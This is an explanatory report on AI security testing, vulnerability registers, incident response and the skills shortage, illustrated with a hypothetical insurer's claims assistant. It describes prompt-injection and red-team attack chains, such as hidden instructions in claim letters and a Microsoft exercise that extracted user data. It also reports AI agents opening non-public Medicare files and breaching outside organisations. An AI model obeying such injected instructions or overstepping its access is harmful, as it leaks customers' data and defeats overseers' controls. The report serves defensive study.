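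| Tool | Main attacks covered | Main gaps | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Evasion | Poisoning, extraction, prompt injection | No code changes from April 2024 to at least September 2025 |
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference about training data | Prompt injection is not one of its main classes | Version 1.20.1 from July 2025 was still the latest in June 2026 |
| garak | Jailbreaks, encoded prompt injection, leaked training data, requests for malware | Few tests of retrieved documents and agents' tools | Version 0.17.0 in September 2026 |
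| PyRIT | Jailbreaks and prompt injection, including long conversations | The tester has to choose the goals and assemble the tests | Version 1.1.0 in September 2026 |

The dates for CleverHans come from Ecosyste.ms, those for ART from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and those for the newer tools from two pages by the consultancy Rubinlake, *Garak Evaluar* and *PyRIT Assess*. CleverHans appears dormant. ART still had about 27,700 downloads a month. According to NewReleases' *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, it can now test recent YOLO models, so it might suit the insurer's damage-recognition model. However, releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical flaw in every version up to 1.20.1. One component loads PyTorch files without the weights_only protection, so a malicious model could run code on the machine testing it.

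Both newer tools are also the basis of commercial products. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, in early access, runs garak's tests. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, in public preview, is built on PyRIT and tests models and agents before they go into use.

None of these tools can rule out a backdoor, because a test prompt is unlikely to contain the trigger. Many of garak's tests concern offensive or dangerous content. If few of those attacks succeed, the insurer still learns very little about whether a letter could make its assistant reveal another customer's file.

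### Errors by the judge

Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the tools' verdicts. In the worst case, garak's judges were wrong about 37% of successful attacks. The tools that used language models as judges were more reliable.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, looked more closely at garak, using about 23,000 responses from three models. They had garak's default judges, most of which look for fixed patterns, and a language model assess the same responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those 22. They measured accuracy in the 22 categories by agreement with another language model, which matched one human's labels on 93% of 200 samples. By that measure, the default judges were right 72% of the time and the first language model 89%.

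In a category about misleading claims, the default judge was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the default judge probably defined success in almost the opposite way from the other models. Better judging is cheap. Using a language model as the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost between $14 and $15, and replacing only the few worst judges raised accuracy to 82% for 15 cents.

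An overall success rate can look right even when the judge gets individual responses wrong. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges from published research to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The first author labelled the responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58, or 5.6%, but only 13 of those were among the 48. The tool missed most of the fake news and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

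Errors like these can change which model looks safer. OpenAI's tool gave Llama-2 a success rate of 3.5% and Llama-3 a rate of 7.7%, while another judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%. The human labels showed little difference between the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal. Under a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

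The most pessimistic study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared language-model judges with 6,642 human labels and found the judges barely better than chance. But people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses, about 22%, to be harmful, which may be the more useful finding. Some attacks in the study try up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and count as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If the model refuses all 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, it will flag about ten, and the attack will count as successful.

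Much of this disagreement is about what counts as harmful, which is partly a matter of opinion, unlike factual questions such as whether an assistant opened the wrong file. In *SynChain* (2026), a language model read agents' execution logs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs and missed no successful attack. *ACEA* (2026) describes a test system that reaches some verdicts without a language model. The tester declares in advance what evidence would prove success, and the software looks for a match.

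The insurer could do this by adding a fictitious customer and policy number to a test database. If that number appears in a reply to anyone else, the attack has worked. An exact search would miss the number if the assistant spelled it out in words, so the insurer should also check which files the assistant opened. The insurer could test the assistant's judgement by submitting the same claim with and without a hidden instruction and comparing the recommendations.

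### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the insurer tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the attacks are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%.

A 1% success rate per attempt is still a problem if attackers can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, and the insurer would need to see about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to show that the rate was that low.

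Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool sends each prompt ten times by default, so the 300 attempts might include only 30 different prompts. If the model nearly always treats repeats the same way, the upper bound is about 9.5% instead of 1%. A judge that misses 30% of successful attacks would also raise a 1% bound to about 1.4%.

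More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can read the model's reply, work out why the prompt failed and refine it, perhaps on a private copy of the base model. The attempts are therefore neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, and repeating the old prompts wouldn't measure how well the new one works.

In Wan and colleagues' results, the success rate depended heavily on the choice of attack. The attack behind the figures above succeeded about 5% of the time. Another attack removes the model's tendency to refuse by altering its internal workings. On the same models and requests, its success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher under every judge. A claimant couldn't use this second attack on the insurer's server, but a tester who had tried only the weaker one would have thought the models much harder to break than they were.

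Testing may never find every weakness in a model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They conclude that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

Fixed prompts also become less informative over time because developers train their models to refuse well-known jailbreaks. A model that refuses these may still be vulnerable to a new one. The developers of garak keep adding harder tests and, according to Rubinlake, advise against relying on pass rates more than six months old.

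### Tests in the release pipeline

Software companies usually run automated tests whenever a developer changes the code, and the pipeline blocks the release if one fails. Attack tests are harder to fit into this process, because a full garak scan can take hours and a person has to check the results it flags. Rubinlake recommends starting with a small set of relevant attacks on a test copy of the system and repeating them after any change to the model or its instructions.

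For the insurer, this could mean testing the assistant on a few dozen hostile letters after every change and running a full scan overnight before each release. Someone would check the hits the next morning and add each confirmed attack to the test set for future versions. The insurer should also withhold some letters from the developers, who might otherwise fine-tune the assistant until it handles only those letters.

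The test should cover the whole assistant, including its database and document search. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application with an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal resources through a specially made file. Testing the model alone would not have found this flaw, although an ordinary vulnerability scanner might have.

Choosing a pass mark is hard. Suppose the pipeline blocks a release if more than five of 100 attacks succeed. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 5% would fail about 38% of the time by chance, so developers might rerun the test until the assistant passed. An assistant with a true rate of 10% would still pass about 6% of the time. More attempts would reduce the noise but take more time and money. The insurer also can't use a pass mark set elsewhere. Rubinlake reports that the garak developers themselves say the scores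 have no scientific validity as a common scale, and it advises against using them alone to decide on a release.

A limit of zero makes sense where something other than the model should prevent the harm. If the assistant's database account is supposed to open only the current claimant's file, a single leaked policy number from the fictitious customer means the restriction is broken. No such guarantee exists for the assistant's recommendations, so the limit there has to depend on how much a wrong payment costs and whether a claims handler checks it. The insurer will still need to detect attacks after release.

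### What red teams leave to people

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that PyRIT helped the team find serious flaws faster and test more widely. But they say it shouldn't replace people, particularly for deciding which risks matter, designing attacks on a whole system, and recognising new kinds of harm.

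One operation shows why attacks on a whole system are hard to automate. The testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of the application's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A scanner that scores each prompt separately might have recorded the first step as a minor leak or missed it.

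The Microsoft team found that language models were good enough to judge simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Human judges have limits too. The annotator in Wan and colleagues' study could tell whether a piece of code would work, but could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

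The Microsoft account is valuable because few teams have tested so many products, but it doesn't include a count of the flaws that people found and PyRIT missed. Red-teamers have an interest in showing that their work needs people, though Microsoft also has an interest in promoting PyRIT. The account dates from January 2025, and models have become much better at planning attacks since then, so it may now be possible to automate some of what the team did by hand.

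Later accounts still describe a large role for people. In the interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner warned against using a language model as a judge without first testing it on the specific task. The study also found no agreed standards for choosing human annotators, so adding a person doesn't guarantee reliable results. Rubinlake, writing after PyRIT's September 2026 release, still considers human experts necessary to interpret results and decide what to fix first.

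Even a careful red team can give false reassurance. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A statement that the insurer has red-teamed its assistant means little unless it includes what the testers tried, which parts of the system they could reach and how they judged success.

Experienced testers may be hard to hire, but the insurer already employs people who know how dishonest claims are written. A claims handler could write 20 dishonest claims in a day or two, some with hidden instructions and others merely persuasive. Testing the assistant on these would probably reveal more about its judgement than thousands of general-purpose jailbreaks. An engineer could then use PyRIT to produce variations of the ones that worked.

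## Recording vulnerabilities and responding to incidents

If the insurer finds a flaw in software that other companies also use, those companies need to hear about it. The public CVE register makes this fairly routine for ordinary software:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the supplier, and both keep it secret while the supplier works on a fix.
2. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is often the supplier itself, decides whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability and gives it an identifier.
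3. An analyst scores its severity from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
4. The supplier releases a fixed version, and the CNA publishes a record of the affected products and versions.
5. Customers' scanners compare the record with the versions on their machines, and the customers install the fix.

### AI flaws that fit the register

A bug in a model-loading library fits this process well. The flaws in Keras and Skops, for example, received identifiers and fixed versions like any other library flaw.

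Prompt injection can also fit a vulnerability record if it affects a particular application. GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract private project discussions. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the exact versions affected, including every version from 16.0 until the fix in 17.6.5. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists flaws in Claude Code and the versions that fix them. However, Expel, which sells security monitoring, reports that scanning technology covered only 44% of the Claude flaws on its list.

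By mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities under the weakness type for prompt injection. The whole CVE register gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Analysts may have filed other prompt injections under a different type, so 29 is a minimum.

A jailbreak that works on the model itself is much harder to record. It doesn't come from a faulty line of code, and it may work on models from several developers. The affected version may also be unclear, since a developer can update a hosted model without customers noticing, and users of an open-weight model make many fine-tuned copies that may or may not share the weakness. More training can make the jailbreak less likely to work, but the developer can rarely say it has fixed the problem.

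This also disrupts the first step, in which the researcher and the supplier keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, raises the question of how this can work for flaws that nobody can patch. Publishing the flaw helps attackers, but keeping it secret leaves customers unaware. Several participants also thought some organisations may prefer not to look for AI flaws because such flaws attract so much attention.

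### One model, several severity scores

Suppose a company sells a claims assistant like the insurer's, and an attacker can control it by hiding an instruction in a letter. The CVSS 3.1 base score combines how easy an attack is with how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The scores below apply the CVSS formula to an attacker who works over the internet and needs neither an account nor a user's help.

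| What the instruction can do | Attack complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the recommendation on the sender's own claim (scored as a small loss of integrity) | Low | 5.3 |
| Read every customer's file | High | 5.9 |
| Read every customer's file | Low | 7.5 |
| Read and alter every customer's file | Low | 9.1 |

The weights could be identical in all four cases, so the model has no single score. The score depends mostly on what the application lets the model do, but also on a judgement about attack complexity. CVSS rates complexity "high" only when an attack needs conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works only some of the time might qualify, but an attacker who can send ten letters for free may not find the attack difficult.

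### Decisions by the CVE programme and suppliers

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, don't let a CNA refuse an identifier just because the product uses AI. The lack of a patch isn't a reason to refuse either. Other rules matter more for AI flaws:

- Getting past a detection technique that is inherently imperfect doesn't normally count as a vulnerability. This probably covers most ways around a prompt-injection filter.
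- A record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected, which is difficult for a jailbreak that works on many models.
- CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available. The insurer's own assistant therefore falls outside the register, however serious the flaw.
- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious may count, so a backdoored model on a hub could qualify.

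Another rule covers applications that are vulnerable because they rely on the same product. Each vulnerable application gets its own identifier if the shared product can be used securely; otherwise, they all share one. It is unclear which case applies to a language model that reads letters from strangers, because an application can limit the damage from a hidden instruction but can't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

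Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* dates the CVE programme's AI working group to August 2024. In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, and the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues this position most fully. A CVE is useful if it helps people find and fix a specific weakness, but an entry for a model being open to hostile inputs would apply to every model. NVIDIA compares the problem to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application, not the database. But language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. If the fault is assigned to the application, the insurer knows which supplier to call, but that supplier may have only a partial fix.

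NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track. This is sensible, since an identifier would let the insurer check for the file and delete it.

Suppliers also set their own limits on which flaws receive CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers. The policy makes sense for patching, since customers have nothing to install, but it is less helpful to a customer who later investigates an incident and wants to know whether the service had a flaw at the time. Practice varies, however. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also runs largely on its supplier's servers, received a critical CVE in June 2025, according to SectigoStore's *4 Key SMB Takeaways from OWASP’s GenAI Security Incident Response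 Guide*.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI security in their disclosure policies. Model extraction was in scope at 90% of vendors, prompt injection at 71% and jailbreaking at 27%. These percentages presumably cover only the vendors that addressed each problem, which would be a few dozen at most.

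Piao and colleagues also class 103 vendors as restrictive, meaning that they reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Since 96 had no channel, only about seven can have had one and rejected AI reports. Most of the group therefore lack any reporting process, and a special policy on AI wouldn't fix that.

Much of the recent news about AI and CVEs is about using AI for security, not securing AI itself. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. This work may still affect the security of AI, because it adds to the queue of vulnerability reports awaiting review. At a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), participants described sharply higher workloads, with many duplicates and false reports. Analysts with these workloads have less time to decide whether an unusual AI flaw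 counts as a vulnerability.

### AI registers and MITRE ATLAS

Other registers accept cases that CVE leaves out. The AI Vulnerability Database sorts AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of any kind of harm from AI. Both can help the insurer learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but a report that a chatbot gave harmful advice doesn't include a software version that a scanner could look for.

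MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, fills one of the gaps that the Microsoft team listed in 2020. Like ATT&CK, its counterpart for ordinary systems, it groups techniques by the attacker's goals, called tactics. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. Two of the tactics don't exist in ATT&CK. One is gaining access to a model, and the other is preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on.

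Suppose a claimant's letter makes the insurer's assistant look up other customers' settlements and send them out. An analyst can use ATLAS to describe this as prompt injection, followed by misuse of an agent's tool and data theft through that tool. Another insurer can then recognise the same sequence even if its product and log format are different. The analyst can also check which of these techniques would leave a trace in the insurer's logs. ATLAS doesn't supply the detection rule, which still depends on what the insurer records and what activity is normal there.

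MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes three levels of evidence for a technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A small security team could start with the realized techniques. The case studies also mix levels of evidence. The first one CyberDefenders describes is an exercise by Microsoft's own red team, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies real-world attacks.

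The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 57 in May 2026. The number of entries depends partly on how many people contribute, so it doesn't measure how fast attacks are increasing. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE credits a project with 16 companies for more than 20 new case studies and over 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. ATLAS now publishes updates monthly, and the project has produced a first rapid report on an emerging incident.

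### How late AI developers noticed

Incident response can't begin until somebody notices the incident. Two cases from 2026 suggest that noticing one can take a long time, even at companies that build the models and employ many specialists. Both were failures to monitor the company's own AI rather than attacks on it. The details of Anthropic's case come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
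|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | Models breached three outside organisations during security tests |
| When it happened | 18 June | From April |
| When the company learned of it | August | By 30 July at the latest |
| When the company disclosed it | 10 September, to the Australian government | 30 July, publicly |

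OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell the Australian government what its agent had done. It took between six and eleven weeks to find out, depending on which day in August it learned of it, and then another 10 to 40 days to report it.

Anthropic's dates are harder to interpret. At least three months passed between the first breach and the disclosure, but Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating, so it could have noticed the breach much earlier than July.

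Two cases can't show how long such companies usually take to notice an incident. An incident caught within an hour may never make the news, and one that nobody notices certainly won't. But the OpenAI case shows that a delay of several weeks is possible. If the insurer deletes its assistant's records after 30 days, a delay that long would leave an investigator with no records to read.

### Investigating a false claim

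In the earlier example, the insurer's assistant recommended paying a false claim in June, and an auditor questioned the claim in August. An analyst must first confirm that this was an attack. The analyst finds the stored letter, which contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim. With ordinary software, the analyst could replay the input and expect the same fault. Microsoft points out that this fails for AI because the same prompt may produce a different output the next day.

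The analyst can still run the letter through the assistant many times, with and without the instruction. Suppose the assistant recommends payment in 14 of 20 runs with the instruction and 3 of 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 such tests, so the instruction clearly has an effect. But it may not have caused the payment in June, because the assistant sometimes recommends payment without it. If the instruction never makes the assistant less likely to recommend payment, it accounts for about 11 of every 14 recommendations made with it present, or 79%.

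This test is possible only if someone stored the letter. It also requires the same weights, standing instructions, settings and retrieved documents as in June. The insurer can keep all of these because it runs its own model, but a company that rents a model may find that the provider has withdrawn the June version.

The analyst then has to find out what the model accessed. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna (2026) explains that investigators usually trace activity from a user account to a computer, then to a program, a file and a time, but he thinks this starts to fail when AI agents do the work. At the insurer, every letter goes through the same account, server and program, so those records look alike whether the claimant is honest or dishonest. The analyst needs records of the database lookups and other tool calls the model made for this particular letter. If the assistant's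 memory carries over between cases, the analyst also has to check whether the instruction was saved there and affected later claims.

If asked why it approved the claim, the assistant would generate a new explanation, which wouldn't be evidence of what happened in June even if it were plausible. The database's log is much better evidence because the model can't write to it.

Containment means stopping further harm. A security team can usually disconnect an infected laptop, but disconnecting the assistant would stop it from reading claims. If the insurer receives 10,000 letters a week and a handler needs five minutes for each, having staff do the assistant's work would take about 833 hours a week, or roughly 21 full-time employees. A cheaper option is to keep the assistant running but withdraw its access to the database and have a handler approve every payment. Going back to an earlier version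 may not help, because that version could be just as easy to manipulate.

An engineer should copy the evidence before anyone changes the system. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, recommends doing this before a favoured explanation becomes the official account. The insurer would copy the letter, the answer, the weights and their hash, the standing instructions, the tool records and the documents as the assistant saw them. It would also have to suspend automatic deletion. The documents are easy to lose because many systems keep only the latest version of their search index.

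The repair depends on the cause. For prompt injection, the insurer can narrow the assistant's permissions, add the letter to its tests and search past letters for similar text. A reworded instruction may still work, so these steps do not remove the vulnerability as an ordinary patch would.

Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. If a dishonest repair shop planted invoices over three years, deleting them from the database doesn't change the weights the model learned from them. The insurer can't dependably remove their influence without retraining. Every version it fine-tuned during those three years may be affected, and an older one may be too outdated to use. The insurer would have to fine-tune the original base model again without the shop's invoices and repeat its tests. It can do this only if it kept a record of which invoices went into each version. It also has to find all the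 bad invoices, and the shop may have used more than one name.

### Published response guides

Several organisations have written guides for such cases. The guides differ mainly in how much the reader needs to know already and how detailed their instructions are.

| Guide | Intended reader | Main help |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) | Security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI | Criteria for telling an AI incident from an ordinary one, arranged by the layer of the system |
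| CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) | Security operations teams | Assigned roles and sample playbooks for particular attacks |
| Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Organisations that need a short introduction | A reminder of which records to keep, including prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources |

The insurer's security team could start with the OWASP guide, because the team must first work out whether the model, the data or the surrounding software failed. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is more useful once the team knows what kind of attack it faces. The practitioner kkmookhey lists its playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection, planted memories, poisoned documents and stolen credentials, each with steps from detection to communication. The playbooks follow the standard CACAO format, so a team can partly automate them if its software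 supports the format.

CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* keeps NIST's stages of incident response and adapts them to AI, which is convenient for teams that already use them. But following a playbook for poisoned data can't recover a missing list of training records, so much of the useful work comes before an incident. An expert panel produced OWASP's guide, and CoSAI's draws on case studies. These are reasonable foundations, but they don't show how much faster a team responds if it follows either guide.

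The insurer also has to decide what should trigger the process. In July 2025, OWASP observed that there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident (quoted in a presentation by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). Staff could send the false claim to the fraud team as a case of customer dishonesty, to the data scientist as a wrong answer or to the security team as an attack. If the fraud team recovers the money and closes the case, the insurer may never look for the instruction in other letters. A workable rule would be that whenever the insurer wrongly pays a claim on the assistant's recommendation, a security analyst searches the letter for hidden text before anyone closes the file.

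## The shortage of people who can secure AI systems

A security analyst can search a claimant's letter for hidden text in a few minutes. Finding out whether the text caused a wrong payment takes broader knowledge, which at the insurer would probably be split among three people. The data scientist who fine-tuned the model would rerun the letter on the version that handled the claim, an application security engineer would determine what the assistant's database account can access, and an incident analyst would save the records before the system deletes them.

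| Field | Work on the claims assistant | What a specialist from this field may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Fine-tunes the model, keeps track of training data, measures how often an instruction changes the recommendation | An odd letter may be an attack, not just unusual data |
| Application security | Restricts the assistant's permissions, checks how it loads files and calls tools | The model may obey text in a well-formed letter, and no patch will stop this completely |
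| Incident analysis | Searches logs, preserves evidence, limits the damage | The same letter may get a different answer the next day, and the cause may be an invoice from three years ago |

Few people know all three fields, partly because of how they enter the work. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) covers 16,029 people responsible for security at their workplaces. Of these, 56% came to security from IT jobs and 10% by studying security. People in IT jobs learn about networks, servers and access rights, but rarely about training a model. Data scientists learn to train models but may never have had to defend a system against intruders.

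The fields also judge success differently. A data scientist usually measures average performance on typical inputs, so a damage-recognition model that is right about 99.9% of photographs seems excellent. An attacker looks for a photograph in the remaining 0.1% and submits it again and again. A security engineer is used to thinking about the worst case, but expects to find a fault in a particular place and fix it.

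Many of the tasks don't require deep knowledge of all three fields. A security engineer with good instructions can turn on logging, refuse pickle files and restrict a database account. Comparing recommendations with and without a hidden instruction requires some statistics. Searching a model's weights for a trigger requires a specialist, but the insurer may never need to do it. The insurer probably needs one or two people who know enough about each field to recognise when a task is beyond their ability.

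### What the interviews found

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw their machine-learning systems. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats. For example, someone might start a sentence about evasion and end it by talking about cryptographic keys. These problems need different defences, because a key can protect a stored model from theft but can't stop a claimant from rewording a letter to evade the model.

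Of the 14 participants who completed a questionnaire, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning and nine had a PhD, but only six had a similar background in security. All the participants worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, since the two multinationals that the researchers approached declined to take part. Larger companies may have more security specialists, so the results may not apply to them.

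The participants tended to think about a whole workflow with several components, whereas many academic researchers who study attacks usually concentrate on a single model. The participants' broader view is an advantage and a good starting point for securing the insurer's assistant, where much of the damage an attack could do depends on the tools around the model.

Confusion about what counts as an attack on a model also makes surveys harder to interpret. In ISC2's study, 11% of respondents reported data poisoning in the past year and 9% model theft. Some may have meant corrupted records or an ordinary data breach, as several respondents did in Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire.

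Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, studied why practitioners don't defend their models. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on a freelancing site, without mentioning security, and interviewed them. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on models, and 20 of the 21 had not put any defence in place.

Participants mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, and attacks on models seldom came up in any of these. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. Nobody had come across model security in an online course. Three had encountered it at university, but none of them could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard about it by chance on a podcast or social media, where the coverage was mostly about attacks.

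The participants also had trouble assessing their own risk. Only one tested models for such attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards. One participant, whose company offered its models through an exposed API, thought evasion required breaking into its internal systems, but anyone who can send inputs to a model can attempt it. Another participant, who worked in banking, trusted the security team to stop an attacker first, which wouldn't help against a customer who extracts data through permitted queries.

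Even participants who wanted to defend their systems faced obstacles. Several had no contact with their company's security specialists, and one data engineer knew little about what the modelling team was going to build with the data. Some expected the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company to deal with attacks. Projects had tight deadlines, and some defences make a model less accurate, a loss that one participant considered unacceptable for a bank. None of the 21 participants knew of a ready-made tool they could use.

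Mink and colleagues looked for barriers rather than measuring how common they are. Freelancers may also have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff. Both interview studies focus on evasion, poisoning and data extraction rather than prompt injection. Practitioners have probably become more aware of attacks since then, because prompt injection gets so much attention. The organisational problems seem to have persisted, since they were still among the most common difficulties in the 2026 monitoring review by Naveed and colleagues.

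### What the surveys measure

A survey of "AI skills" may measure the ability to secure AI systems or the ability to use AI for other security work. Surveys of general security staffing are often cited alongside them. Finding out how many people can secure a model requires separating the three.

SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) surveys 947 people, mostly security managers, with some human-resources staff. SANS sells security training, and its partner GIAC sells certifications. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveys 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. PwC, a consultancy, advises companies on these problems.

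IT-Online reported the results of a global survey by Fortinet, which sells security products and training. *Navigating the 2026 Tech Talent Landscape* (Carter, 2026) discusses a survey of hiring managers by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and sells courses. KodeKloud, a training company, sponsored it. ISC2, whose 2025 study is described above, is a membership body that sells security certificates.

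| Survey | Result | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 50% of security leaders named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest preparedness gaps | Readiness to secure AI |
| ISC2 | 35% chose defending models from attack as a key AI skill | Skill in securing AI |
| ISC2 | 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats | Skill in using AI |
| Fortinet | 60% had most trouble recruiting security staff with AI experience | Unclear, probably more about using AI |
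| Fortinet | 56% named a lack of security skills as a top cause of breaches | General security staffing |
| SANS | 60% had a bigger problem with missing skills than with hiring enough people | General security staffing |
| Linux Foundation | Employers were three and a half times more likely to train existing staff than to hire | General technology staffing |

Only the first two rows concern securing AI, and neither measures how many people can do it. A company can be unprepared because it lacks money or tools rather than skilled people. ISC2's respondents chose the skills they considered important, not necessarily the ones their teams lacked. ISC2 also describes these respondents as focused on AI skills. If it asked only the 41% who had named AI as a pressing skills need, the 35% would be about 14% of the full sample. Pentera's survey is more direct evidence of a shortage, since half of its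 security leaders named a lack of expertise as an obstacle to protecting AI.

The PwC result sometimes appears with a different number. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 52% considered adversarial AI attacks the biggest preparedness gap. On PwC's page, that number comes from a question about "AI-enabled attacks", where adversarial attacks and data poisoning each received 52%, behind autonomous botnets at 53%. That question mixes attacks on AI with attacks that use AI, so the 50% figure is a better measure of concern about securing AI systems.

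The subject of PwC's survey also changes between editions, so the results don't show a trend in a single problem. In the previous edition, PwC (2025) reported that 50% of respondents named a lack of knowledge, and 41% a lack of skills, as obstacles to using AI for cyber defence.

SANS's 60% comes from a question with only two options, so it shows which problem respondents found worse, not how bad it was. When SANS asked about the size of the skills gap, 48% reported at least a moderate gap (13% extreme and 35% moderate), 33% a minor one and 19% none. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS, 2026) nevertheless presents the 60% as the share of organisations whose teams "lack the right skills to defend against today's threats".

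The same summary reports that 27% had breaches "directly tied to capability gaps". In the full report, respondents could tick a breach in a list of effects of skills gaps "within the cybersecurity industry", so some may have been thinking of the industry rather than their own employer. Those who had suffered a breach would have had to judge whether better skills would have prevented it, and nobody checked their answers. It is also possible that none of these breaches involved an AI system.

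Fortinet's 56% has the same weakness. Its question about recruiting relates more directly to AI but is still vague. The skills respondents wanted for adopting AI included model development (55%), oversight of AI tools (54%) and security automation (52%). A person could have all three skills without knowing how to investigate a prompt injection.

Nearly all these surveys come from companies that sell training, which have an interest in finding a shortage of skills. Their results could still be right, and the shortage they report is consistent with the two interview studies and the Microsoft interviews of 2020. But the surveys can't show whether knowledge of attacks on models has become more common since 2020.

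### Evidence from hiring and daily practice

Job ads are better evidence in one respect, because an employer who posts one usually intends to hire. The AI Workforce Consortium found that 28.5% of security job ads in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Markovic's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) says Cisco, which sells security products, led the research. An ad asking for experience with an AI tool that sorts alerts would presumably count, so the doubling doesn't measure demand for people who can secure models.

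Rob T. Lee of SANS counted more than 2,500 ads for jobs with the title of AI or machine-learning security engineer in March 2026. This suggests that a number of these jobs now exist, but the same ad may appear on several sites, and the count doesn't show how many jobs went unfilled.

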